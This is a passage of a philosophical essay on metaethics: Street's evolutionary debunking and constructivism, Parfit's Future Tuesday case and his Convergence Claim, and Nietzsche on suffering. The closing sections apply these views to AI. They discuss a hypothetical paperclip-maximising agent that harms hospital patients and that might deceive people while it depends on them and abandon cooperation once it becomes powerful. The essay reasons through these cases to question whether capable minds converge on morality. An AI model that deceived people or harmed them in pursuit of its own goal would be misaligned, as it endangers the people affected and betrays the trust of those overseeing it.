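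This assumes that they are good, and Parfit defended making assumptions of that sort. If a despot ordered you to show that a clock was right without assuming anything about the correct time, you would fail, but the clock might still be right. Street replies that we can't vindicate a process that forms our beliefs merely by citing the beliefs it produced. She doesn't ask for a proof that would satisfy a complete sceptic. *Applications in Metaethics* quotes her comparison with eyesight. If you see six chairs and a table, and conclude that your eyes are reliable because there really are six chairs and a table, you have learned nothing about your eyes. It is more helpful to point out that animals can bump into objects, eat them and be eaten by them, so those that detected objects accurately tended to survive. You still need your senses to know this, but it explains why they would be accurate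 whatever was in the room.

Chappell calls the helpful kind of explanation constitutive, because it relies only on the general nature of a subject, such as the fact that objects have causal powers. In a substantive explanation, we assume particular truths about the subject and then show how our faculties would lead us to them. Realists can give only substantive explanations of moral knowledge. Street thinks these are worthless and compares the realist to someone who insists without independent evidence that they have won the New York lottery. Chappell replies that a lottery has known odds because a chance mechanism picks the winner, whereas nothing similar forces us to think that pain is as likely to be good as bad.

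He is right that Street has not justified her odds. But people who thought pain good could defend their view in the same way. Chappell accepts this and says that their view is wrong in substance but not in structure. A realist can accept that answer, though it would not have eased Parfit's worry about able people who disagree.

### Reasons from the agent's own standpoint

Street's constructivism lets her give a constitutive explanation. On her view, what you have reason to do depends on which judgements about your reasons would survive in reflective equilibrium, after you had tested all your values against one another and against the facts. Selection gave us many of our first values, and the truth about our reasons depends on those values, so it is no coincidence if we get much of it right. In a passage that Julia Driver quotes in Kirchin's collection *Reading Parfit* (2017), Street says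 that an agent's reasons are "a function of his or her particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points", so someone who began life with entirely different values would have had entirely different reasons.

On Street's view, you can think you have a reason when you don't. Suppose a man thinks he has a reason to treat foreigners worse than his neighbours. Street says he is mistaken if this judgement would not survive in reflective equilibrium, perhaps because it rests on false beliefs about foreigners or conflicts with a commitment to fairness that he holds more deeply. He could be wrong about this all his life. But his own values set the standard, so if they fully support this judgement, he is not mistaken.

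In his handout, Berker raises a problem about other people's reasons. On Street's view, your reasons depend on your values, so the fact that selection gave me my values doesn't explain how I could be reliable about your reasons. I could work out your reasons from what you value, but only if I already knew that constructivism was true. Street thinks that anyone who makes normative judgements at all is committed to constructivism. Berker doubts this, because her case for the view relies on normative intuitions that someone could reject. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, also attacks the view's supposed strengths, including the claim that it needs no substantive normative assumptions. In his published paper on Street, *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (2014), Berker argues that evolution tells us almost nothing about what ultimately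 grounds normative truths.

Constructivists are troubled most by the intuition about what Street calls ideally coherent eccentrics, imagined agents who have strange values but are fully informed and consistent. One is a Caligula whose values all support torturing people for fun. Another spends his life counting blades of grass. Street accepts that this Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people. The rest of us may have excellent reasons to stop him, but those reasons come from our values, which he need not share.

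### Agony on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he never cares about those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will be his and will hurt as much as on any other day. Parfit calls this preference irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it less.

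Street replied in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", which Chappell discusses in his blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She asks what a man with this indifference would be like in detail. If he starts to care about his pain when Tuesday arrives, his preferences conflict. On Monday he schedules a painful operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it. We may object to his Monday plans much as we would object to one person's hurting another. So Street turns to a man she calls Indy, whose preferences never change. On Tuesdays, Indy doesn't mind his pain even while he is having it. He is like a monk who can detach himself from the heat of burning coals, and once we picture him this way he seems odd but not obviously irrational.

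Chappell thinks that Street has changed the example. Indy hardly suffers on Tuesdays, so he has the ordinary preference for having pain when it won't bother him. Alone in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because he no longer minded the pain. To test whether the date itself matters to him, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday from a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he looks just as irrational as before.

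This returns the argument to Parfit's original case, in which the man minds the pain in the normal way once Tuesday comes. Street can no longer make him seem reasonable by picturing him as calm about it. But she can still say that a man who chose to have the pain on Tuesday, with full information and no conflict among his values, would be making no mistake by his own standards. His choice seems irrational to us, and her evolutionary argument offers an explanation of why it would seem so even if it weren't.

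Street's 2006 paper gives a more general argument about pain. Suppose pain is just a kind of sensation, which a creature might like or dislike. Then a patient with a broken leg could take a miracle drug that made him enjoy the sensation, and it is hard to believe that the sensation itself would still give him a reason to stop it. Suppose instead that a sensation is a pain only if the creature having it feels some urge to stop it. Then the badness of pain depends partly on that urge, which Street counts as an evaluative attitude.

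Parfit could accept this, because he didn't think that a sensation would be bad if the person having it didn't dislike it. He claimed that someone who *will* dislike a pain has a reason to avoid it now, whether or not he now cares. Indy's case doesn't contradict this. Parfit and Street disagree about the man who doesn't care on Monday that he will scream in pain on Tuesday.

### Why there was no settlement

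When Parfit says that the Tuesday agony matters, he means that the man has a reason to care about it whatever he values. When Street says that something matters, she means that it matters *to* someone, or would if they thought their own values through. In "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters", her essay for Singer's collection, she denies that anything matters in Parfit's sense and thinks that we lose nothing worth having. Parfit would not have accepted her sense of mattering as a substitute for his. When Driver defended a milder constructivism, on which things still matter "as much as anything can be said to 'matter'", Parfit replied that this view implies that nothing matters in his sense.

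Railton and Gibbard could accept Parfit's irreducibly normative truths because he had explained that they require nothing further to exist. Street's objection was never to extra entities. In 2006 she noted that several non-naturalists deny adding mysterious properties to the world, and she still included them among her targets. Even if she and Parfit had agreed on what "property" and "fact" mean, they would still have disagreed about whether the man has a reason on Monday to avoid Tuesday's agony. Parfit says that he does, while Street says that it depends on the man, and neither could concede without abandoning the main point of their view.

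Parfit's settlement with Railton left the same question open. In the 1980s, Railton identified a person's non-moral good with what that person would want themselves to want if they were fully informed. Street classes this account as antirealist, and it is on her side of the disagreement with Parfit. If a fully informed Ann would no longer want herself to care about living longer, a longer life is no longer part of her good.

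## Would fully informed, rational agents come to share values?

Parfit and Street can both imagine someone who knows all the facts, has consistent values and still doesn't care about agony on a future Tuesday. But Parfit predicted that people who thought carefully enough would nearly all agree about what matters. He defended this prediction, which he called the Convergence Claim, in Volumes Two and Three.

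### The Convergence Claim

In a passage from Volume Two that Janaway quotes in *Attitudes to suffering*, Parfit imagines people who have learned every non-normative fact that bears on a question, share their normative concepts, have followed the arguments and thought them through with care, and are not subject to anything that distorts their judgement. He predicts that in these conditions we would all hold similar normative beliefs. Elsewhere in Volume Two, Parfit says only that "nearly all" of us would, and he keeps this weaker wording in *Nietzsche’s Mountain*, his chapter on the subject in Volume Three.

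This is an empirical prediction that people in these conditions would have similar beliefs, not that they would want the same things or act in the same way. In his *Responses*, Parfit says that some normative questions have no answer and that comparisons between very different goods are often imprecise. Ideal thinkers therefore needn't agree on exactly how the life of a great composer compares with that of a great doctor. But he insists that conflicting moral theories can't all be true, so he couldn't dismiss a deep conflict between ideal thinkers as harmless.

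Parfit needs the prediction because he thinks we know basic normative truths by intuition. If many people in ideal conditions had deeply conflicting intuitions, he would have to believe that he could recognise these truths and those people could not. "How could we be so special?" he asks, in a passage that Chappell quotes.

Two of the conditions could protect the claim from almost any counterexample, because Parfit can say that anyone who still disagrees is using a different concept or that something has distorted their thinking. This is reasonable if we have evidence of the distortion other than the disagreement itself. Otherwise we learn very little from the prediction. Disagreement among careful people also has a more ordinary explanation. The review of *On What Matters, Volume III* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that on most hard questions the strongest considerations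 support different answers. Two unbiased people could appreciate all of these considerations and still weigh them differently.

### Nietzsche on suffering

Parfit tested the claim on Friedrich Nietzsche, whom he considered the most influential and admired moral philosopher of the last two centuries. The test concerned what Parfit called the double badness of suffering, the belief that all suffering is in itself bad for the sufferer and is also impersonally bad. He admitted that people still disagree about the impersonal part, since some think it good that wrongdoers suffer as they deserve. But he thought even they must accept that suffering is bad for the sufferer, because otherwise it wouldn't be a punishment. He thought we had already reached "sufficient agreement" on this point.

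Nietzsche seems not to have agreed that suffering is bad. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, he mocks people who want to abolish suffering and says that the discipline of suffering has produced every enhancement of humanity so far. In Volume Two, Parfit answers that Nietzsche only *tried* to believe that suffering isn't bad, because he needed to come to terms with his own. Parfit also says that Nietzsche contradicted himself and that some of his more violent remarks were not sane.

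Janaway finds most of this unfair. Nietzsche wrote *Beyond Good and Evil* before the late works that raise doubts about his sanity. Parfit's evidence that Nietzsche contradicted himself includes a passage from 1882, in which he complains that religious people don't subject their experiences to reason, and one from 1888, in which he treats trust in reason as a sign of decline. Nietzsche published for sixteen years, and most authors would change their minds at least that much in that time.

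Janaway also thinks that Nietzsche's view of suffering is plausible. Some people grow through suffering and could not have become who they are without it. Parfit could say that their suffering was bad but had good effects, like a painful operation. Janaway replies that Nietzsche did not regard suffering as merely a means to growth, and that it is hard to read him as treating it as a bad part of a good whole. On this reading, suffering as such has no fixed value. We have reason to want suffering that we can give meaning to through growth, and reason not to want suffering that remains brute and meaningless.

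How much this damages Parfit's argument depends on the kind of suffering. His usual examples are extreme physical pains, such as the touch of red-hot iron, and Janaway doesn't suggest that Nietzsche recommended those. Bernard Reginster, whom Janaway discusses, takes Nietzsche to be praising difficulty, like Beethoven's struggle to break with traditional harmony. Janaway doubts that this reading covers bereavement or chronic illness. Parfit's claim about agony therefore holds up fairly well, but his claim about *all* suffering, which is the one he said people sufficiently agreed on, does not.

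In *Nietzsche and the hope of normative convergence*, from Singer's collection, Huddleston (2017) pressed Parfit on Nietzsche's views about suffering and inequality. Sepielli thinks Huddleston showed Nietzsche to be a more formidable opponent than Parfit wanted him to be. Parfit replied in *Nietzsche’s Mountain* that although Nietzsche sometimes denied that suffering is bad in itself, for most of his life he did not believe this. That may be true of Nietzsche's life, but the Convergence Claim is about what people would believe after careful thought, and some careful people might still reach a view that Nietzsche held for only a few years. Delon (2024), in *Strangers to ourselves*, has offered a new Nietzschean challenge to the badness of suffering, so the view still has defenders.

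Sepielli suggests a better reply, which is that Nietzsche may have cared less about which values are correct than about which are good for us to adopt. When he attacked the morality of pity, he may have meant that it does harm, and someone could believe that while agreeing with Parfit about suffering. But Sepielli mainly argues that Parfit should have given up the assumptions that made Nietzsche's dissent look so threatening.

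Parfit also avoided Nietzsche's best-known method, casting suspicion on moral beliefs by tracing their history. He said that the origins of morality tell us very little about its value, and quoted a line of Nietzsche's to that effect. Janaway objects that the line comes from an early book and may not be about this method. Parfit's position is also odd, since he had granted in the same volume that an evolutionary origin would count strongly against our normative beliefs.

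### Actual and merely possible disagreement

Parfit accepted that there could be coherent beings who think pain is good, but this didn't trouble him much. If we claim to have some ability, he wrote, "it is no objection that we might have lacked this ability". Someone with good eyesight needn't doubt what she sees just because she might have been born blind.

Chappell thinks that this answer is right and that it works equally well if the other beings exist. Suppose we meet aliens who know every relevant fact, never reason badly and sincerely think that pain is good. If we could trust our own view when the aliens were imaginary, Chappell sees no reason to stop trusting it when they turn out to be real. Actual disagreement matters when it may be a sign that someone has made a mistake. If your thermometer shows a different temperature from mine, one of them is wrong, and it could be mine. But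 the aliens have made no mistake in their reasoning, and we can suppose that we haven't either. We differ in our starting assumptions, and we already knew that theirs were coherent.

In Volume Three, Parfit replied that the mere possibility of such disagreement would be "a much weaker challenge" than deep actual disagreement. One defence of this reply appeals to track records. Parfit and his opponents both believe what seems self-evident to them after careful thought. If half the people who use this method reach one answer and half reach the opposite, it isn't a reliable way of finding the truth, but imaginary people can't add to its record. Chappell responds that our starting intuitions are part of our method, so people who think pain is bad and people who think it is good are using different methods, which we should assess separately. This seems too generous, because anyone could protect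 any belief in this way, however many careful people rejected it.

Parfit seems to be right about other human beings, who got their starting intuitions in much the same way as we did. If theirs are badly wrong, ours may be too. Chappell's argument is stronger for beings with a very different history. If engineers built a machine to believe that pain is good, its belief would not be evidence about pain, because the engineers chose what it would believe.

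### Truth, discovery and motivation

It is easy to run together three claims about rational agents and morality:

- There are normative truths that apply to every agent.
- Sufficiently capable minds would discover these truths.
- Discovering them would move those minds to act.

Parfit asserts that there are normative truths for every agent, and that our reasons don't depend even on what we "would in fact want after informed deliberation". On this view, a well-informed person might deliberate for a long time and still not want what they have most reason to want.

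Parfit's Convergence Claim is much more limited on whether agents would discover normative truths. It covers only people who share the same normative concepts and are free of every distorting influence. He thinks normative truths have no causal effects, so on his view they can't lead anyone to discover them. If nearly all human beings would agree about agony, that may be because they are alike, in which case their agreement wouldn't show what other minds would think. Moral realists needn't claim that agents would discover moral truths. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* treats the possibility of knowing these truths as an extra claim that most realists accept.

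Chappell is a realist, but he claims less than Parfit does. He thinks that some psychologies fit the normative truths, in that they incline people to believe and want the right things. But nothing guarantees that a careful thinker will have such a psychology, and there is no neutral test for it. In his view, those of us who have one are lucky, but this luck doesn't make our beliefs less reliable.

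Parfit didn't claim that knowing a normative truth is always enough to move someone. Bernard Williams had asked what effect reasons of Parfit's kind would have on people who didn't already care. Parfit answered that it can matter greatly whether people act wrongly even if the wrongness of their acts has no effect on them. He thought reasons apply even to people who can't respond to them. On this view, a psychopath has a reason not to hurt you even though telling him so may achieve nothing.

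The answer depends partly on what "rational" means. Parfit calls a man irrational if he doesn't care about the agony he will feel on future Tuesdays, even if he is well informed and consistent. If being fully rational includes caring about what we have reason to care about, fully rational agents will share many values, but only by definition. This doesn't help us predict what a consistent, well-informed agent will want.

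### An agent that wants only paperclips

Parfit doesn't discuss artificial intelligence in this part of his work, so what follows is inference from his view and those of his critics. At the end of Volume Three he does hope that "future humans, or supra-humans" will achieve great goods, but this hope concerns what our successors could do.

Suppose engineers build an agent that knows all the relevant facts, makes no logical errors and wants only to make paperclips. It is about to melt down a hospital's steel beds, and the patients will suffer terribly.

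On Parfit's view, what this suffering is like gives the agent a reason to leave the beds alone, and a much stronger reason than any it has to make paperclips. If it believes it has no such reason, it is mistaken. But it may have no beliefs about reasons, since it could predict events and make plans without using the concept. It would then have no false belief about reasons, but would fail to respond to one. Parfit's prediction of convergence also wouldn't apply to it, because it wouldn't share our normative concepts. It may also need some experience of pain to grasp what agony is. Even if it acquired all these concepts and agreed with Parfit, it might still melt the beds.

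Railton thinks natural facts about the patients can make the act wrong, because they fill the role that the concept of wrongness specifies. An agent that denied this would be making a mistake about the world, much like a mistake about what heat is. In principle, it could correct the mistake by studying ethics as it would study chemistry. But Railton held in 1986 that a rational agent may have no reason to obey moral demands, and this agent looks like a good example, since it could learn everything about right and wrong and still go on making paperclips.

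Gibbard would have us ask what to do if we were in the agent's exact position, wanting only paperclips. Most of us would plan to spare the patients even then. The agent plans to melt the beds, so we disagree with it in plan and can call it mistaken. In doing so, we express our own plan without identifying an error that the agent could find by checking its facts or logic. If the agent's plans are consistent, reflection may well leave them unchanged.

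On Street's view, the paperclip-making agent is an ideally coherent eccentric, like her Caligula. She holds that it has conclusive reason to make paperclips and is making no mistake, though we have excellent reasons to stop it. Reflection wouldn't change its mind, because its values already fit together and it already knows the facts.

An argument of Chappell's gives some reason to doubt this verdict. Suppose Parfit believes that he ought to spare the patients even if he came to want only paperclips, and that this belief survives all the scrutiny he can give it. On Street's view, judgements that survive such scrutiny are true. But she must also say that if Parfit wanted only paperclips, he would have no reason to spare anyone. Chappell reports that Street accepts that she must therefore show that realism fails such scrutiny from every possible agent's standpoint. She could instead apply her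 test only to people's judgements about their actual, present circumstances, but then, Chappell says, she would have no account of what makes judgements about imagined cases true. This is a serious problem for Street. But even if Parfit is right and the agent does have a reason to stop, it may never act on that reason.

The four philosophers disagree about whether the agent is mistaken, but none of their views gives us good reason to expect that thinking longer would make the agent stop.

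### Could machines learn what matters?

Some people hope that if morality is objective, a sufficiently intelligent AI will work it out for itself and behave well. The AI researcher known as davidad, who greatly admires Volume Three, has expressed a similar hope. Parfit's book gives it little support. There would have to be moral truths, the AI would have to discover them, and discovering them would have to change what it did. Parfit argues that there are such truths, but he doesn't show that an artificial mind would discover them, and he denies that everyone who discovers them is moved by them. For the same reason, his realism doesn't support letting AIs replace us because they would be better at pursuing what is objectively good. We would first need to know that they had discovered what is good and cared about it.

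The way people train AI systems gives more reason for hope. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what is cruel, unfair or worth doing. An ideal reasoner could perhaps predict its observations without any beliefs about what matters, but to predict human writing well, a language model has to represent the concepts that people use. It may therefore meet Parfit's condition about shared concepts far better than the paperclip agent does. People came to know necessary truths about numbers partly by trying to keep track of ordinary things, and a model might similarly come to know necessary truths about reasons by learning to predict people.

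A model trained on human writing might also learn only what people *say* about reasons. An anthropologist can predict which acts a religion forbids without thinking that those acts are wrong. Human writing includes both Nietzsche and Parfit, and being able to predict both doesn't settle who is right. Similar values in separately trained models wouldn't show much either. The models learn from much of the same text, so they could agree for the same reason that students who share a textbook make the same mistakes. Agreement between models that had learned from very different moral traditions would be more impressive, though their human sources would still have a great deal in common.

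Railton was more hopeful about moral learning, for reasons that don't depend on his naturalism. In his 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he says that we can't give machines our value system, because we don't have just one, but we could try to enable a machine "to learn the most justified value system". He notes that children's moral development keeps pace with their understanding of causes, of other people's minds and of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A machine that has to get on with people and other machines needs the same kinds of understanding. It also has to find arrangements that benefit everyone involved, and to show that others can trust it. Railton thinks we can justify such arrangements impartially.

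Railton doesn't think engineers must discover the one true moral theory before they try to build a machine that behaves well. Statisticians still argue about the right theory of evidence, but engineers can build a robot that learns about its surroundings by using methods that work reasonably well on any of the leading theories. Railton recommends something similar for ethics, where most theories take impartiality and mutual benefit seriously. He admits that his own moral and metaethical views may well be wrong, and he wants a machine that would still behave acceptably if they were.

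This is sensible advice about what to build, but it doesn't show that every capable mind would become moral. The paperclip agent would also gain from understanding other people's interests, because it could then bargain with or deceive them. While it needed their help, it might keep its promises and look after the hospital. If it became powerful enough to do without them, mutual benefit would no longer give it a motive to spare the patients, so it would need some other reason to care about them.
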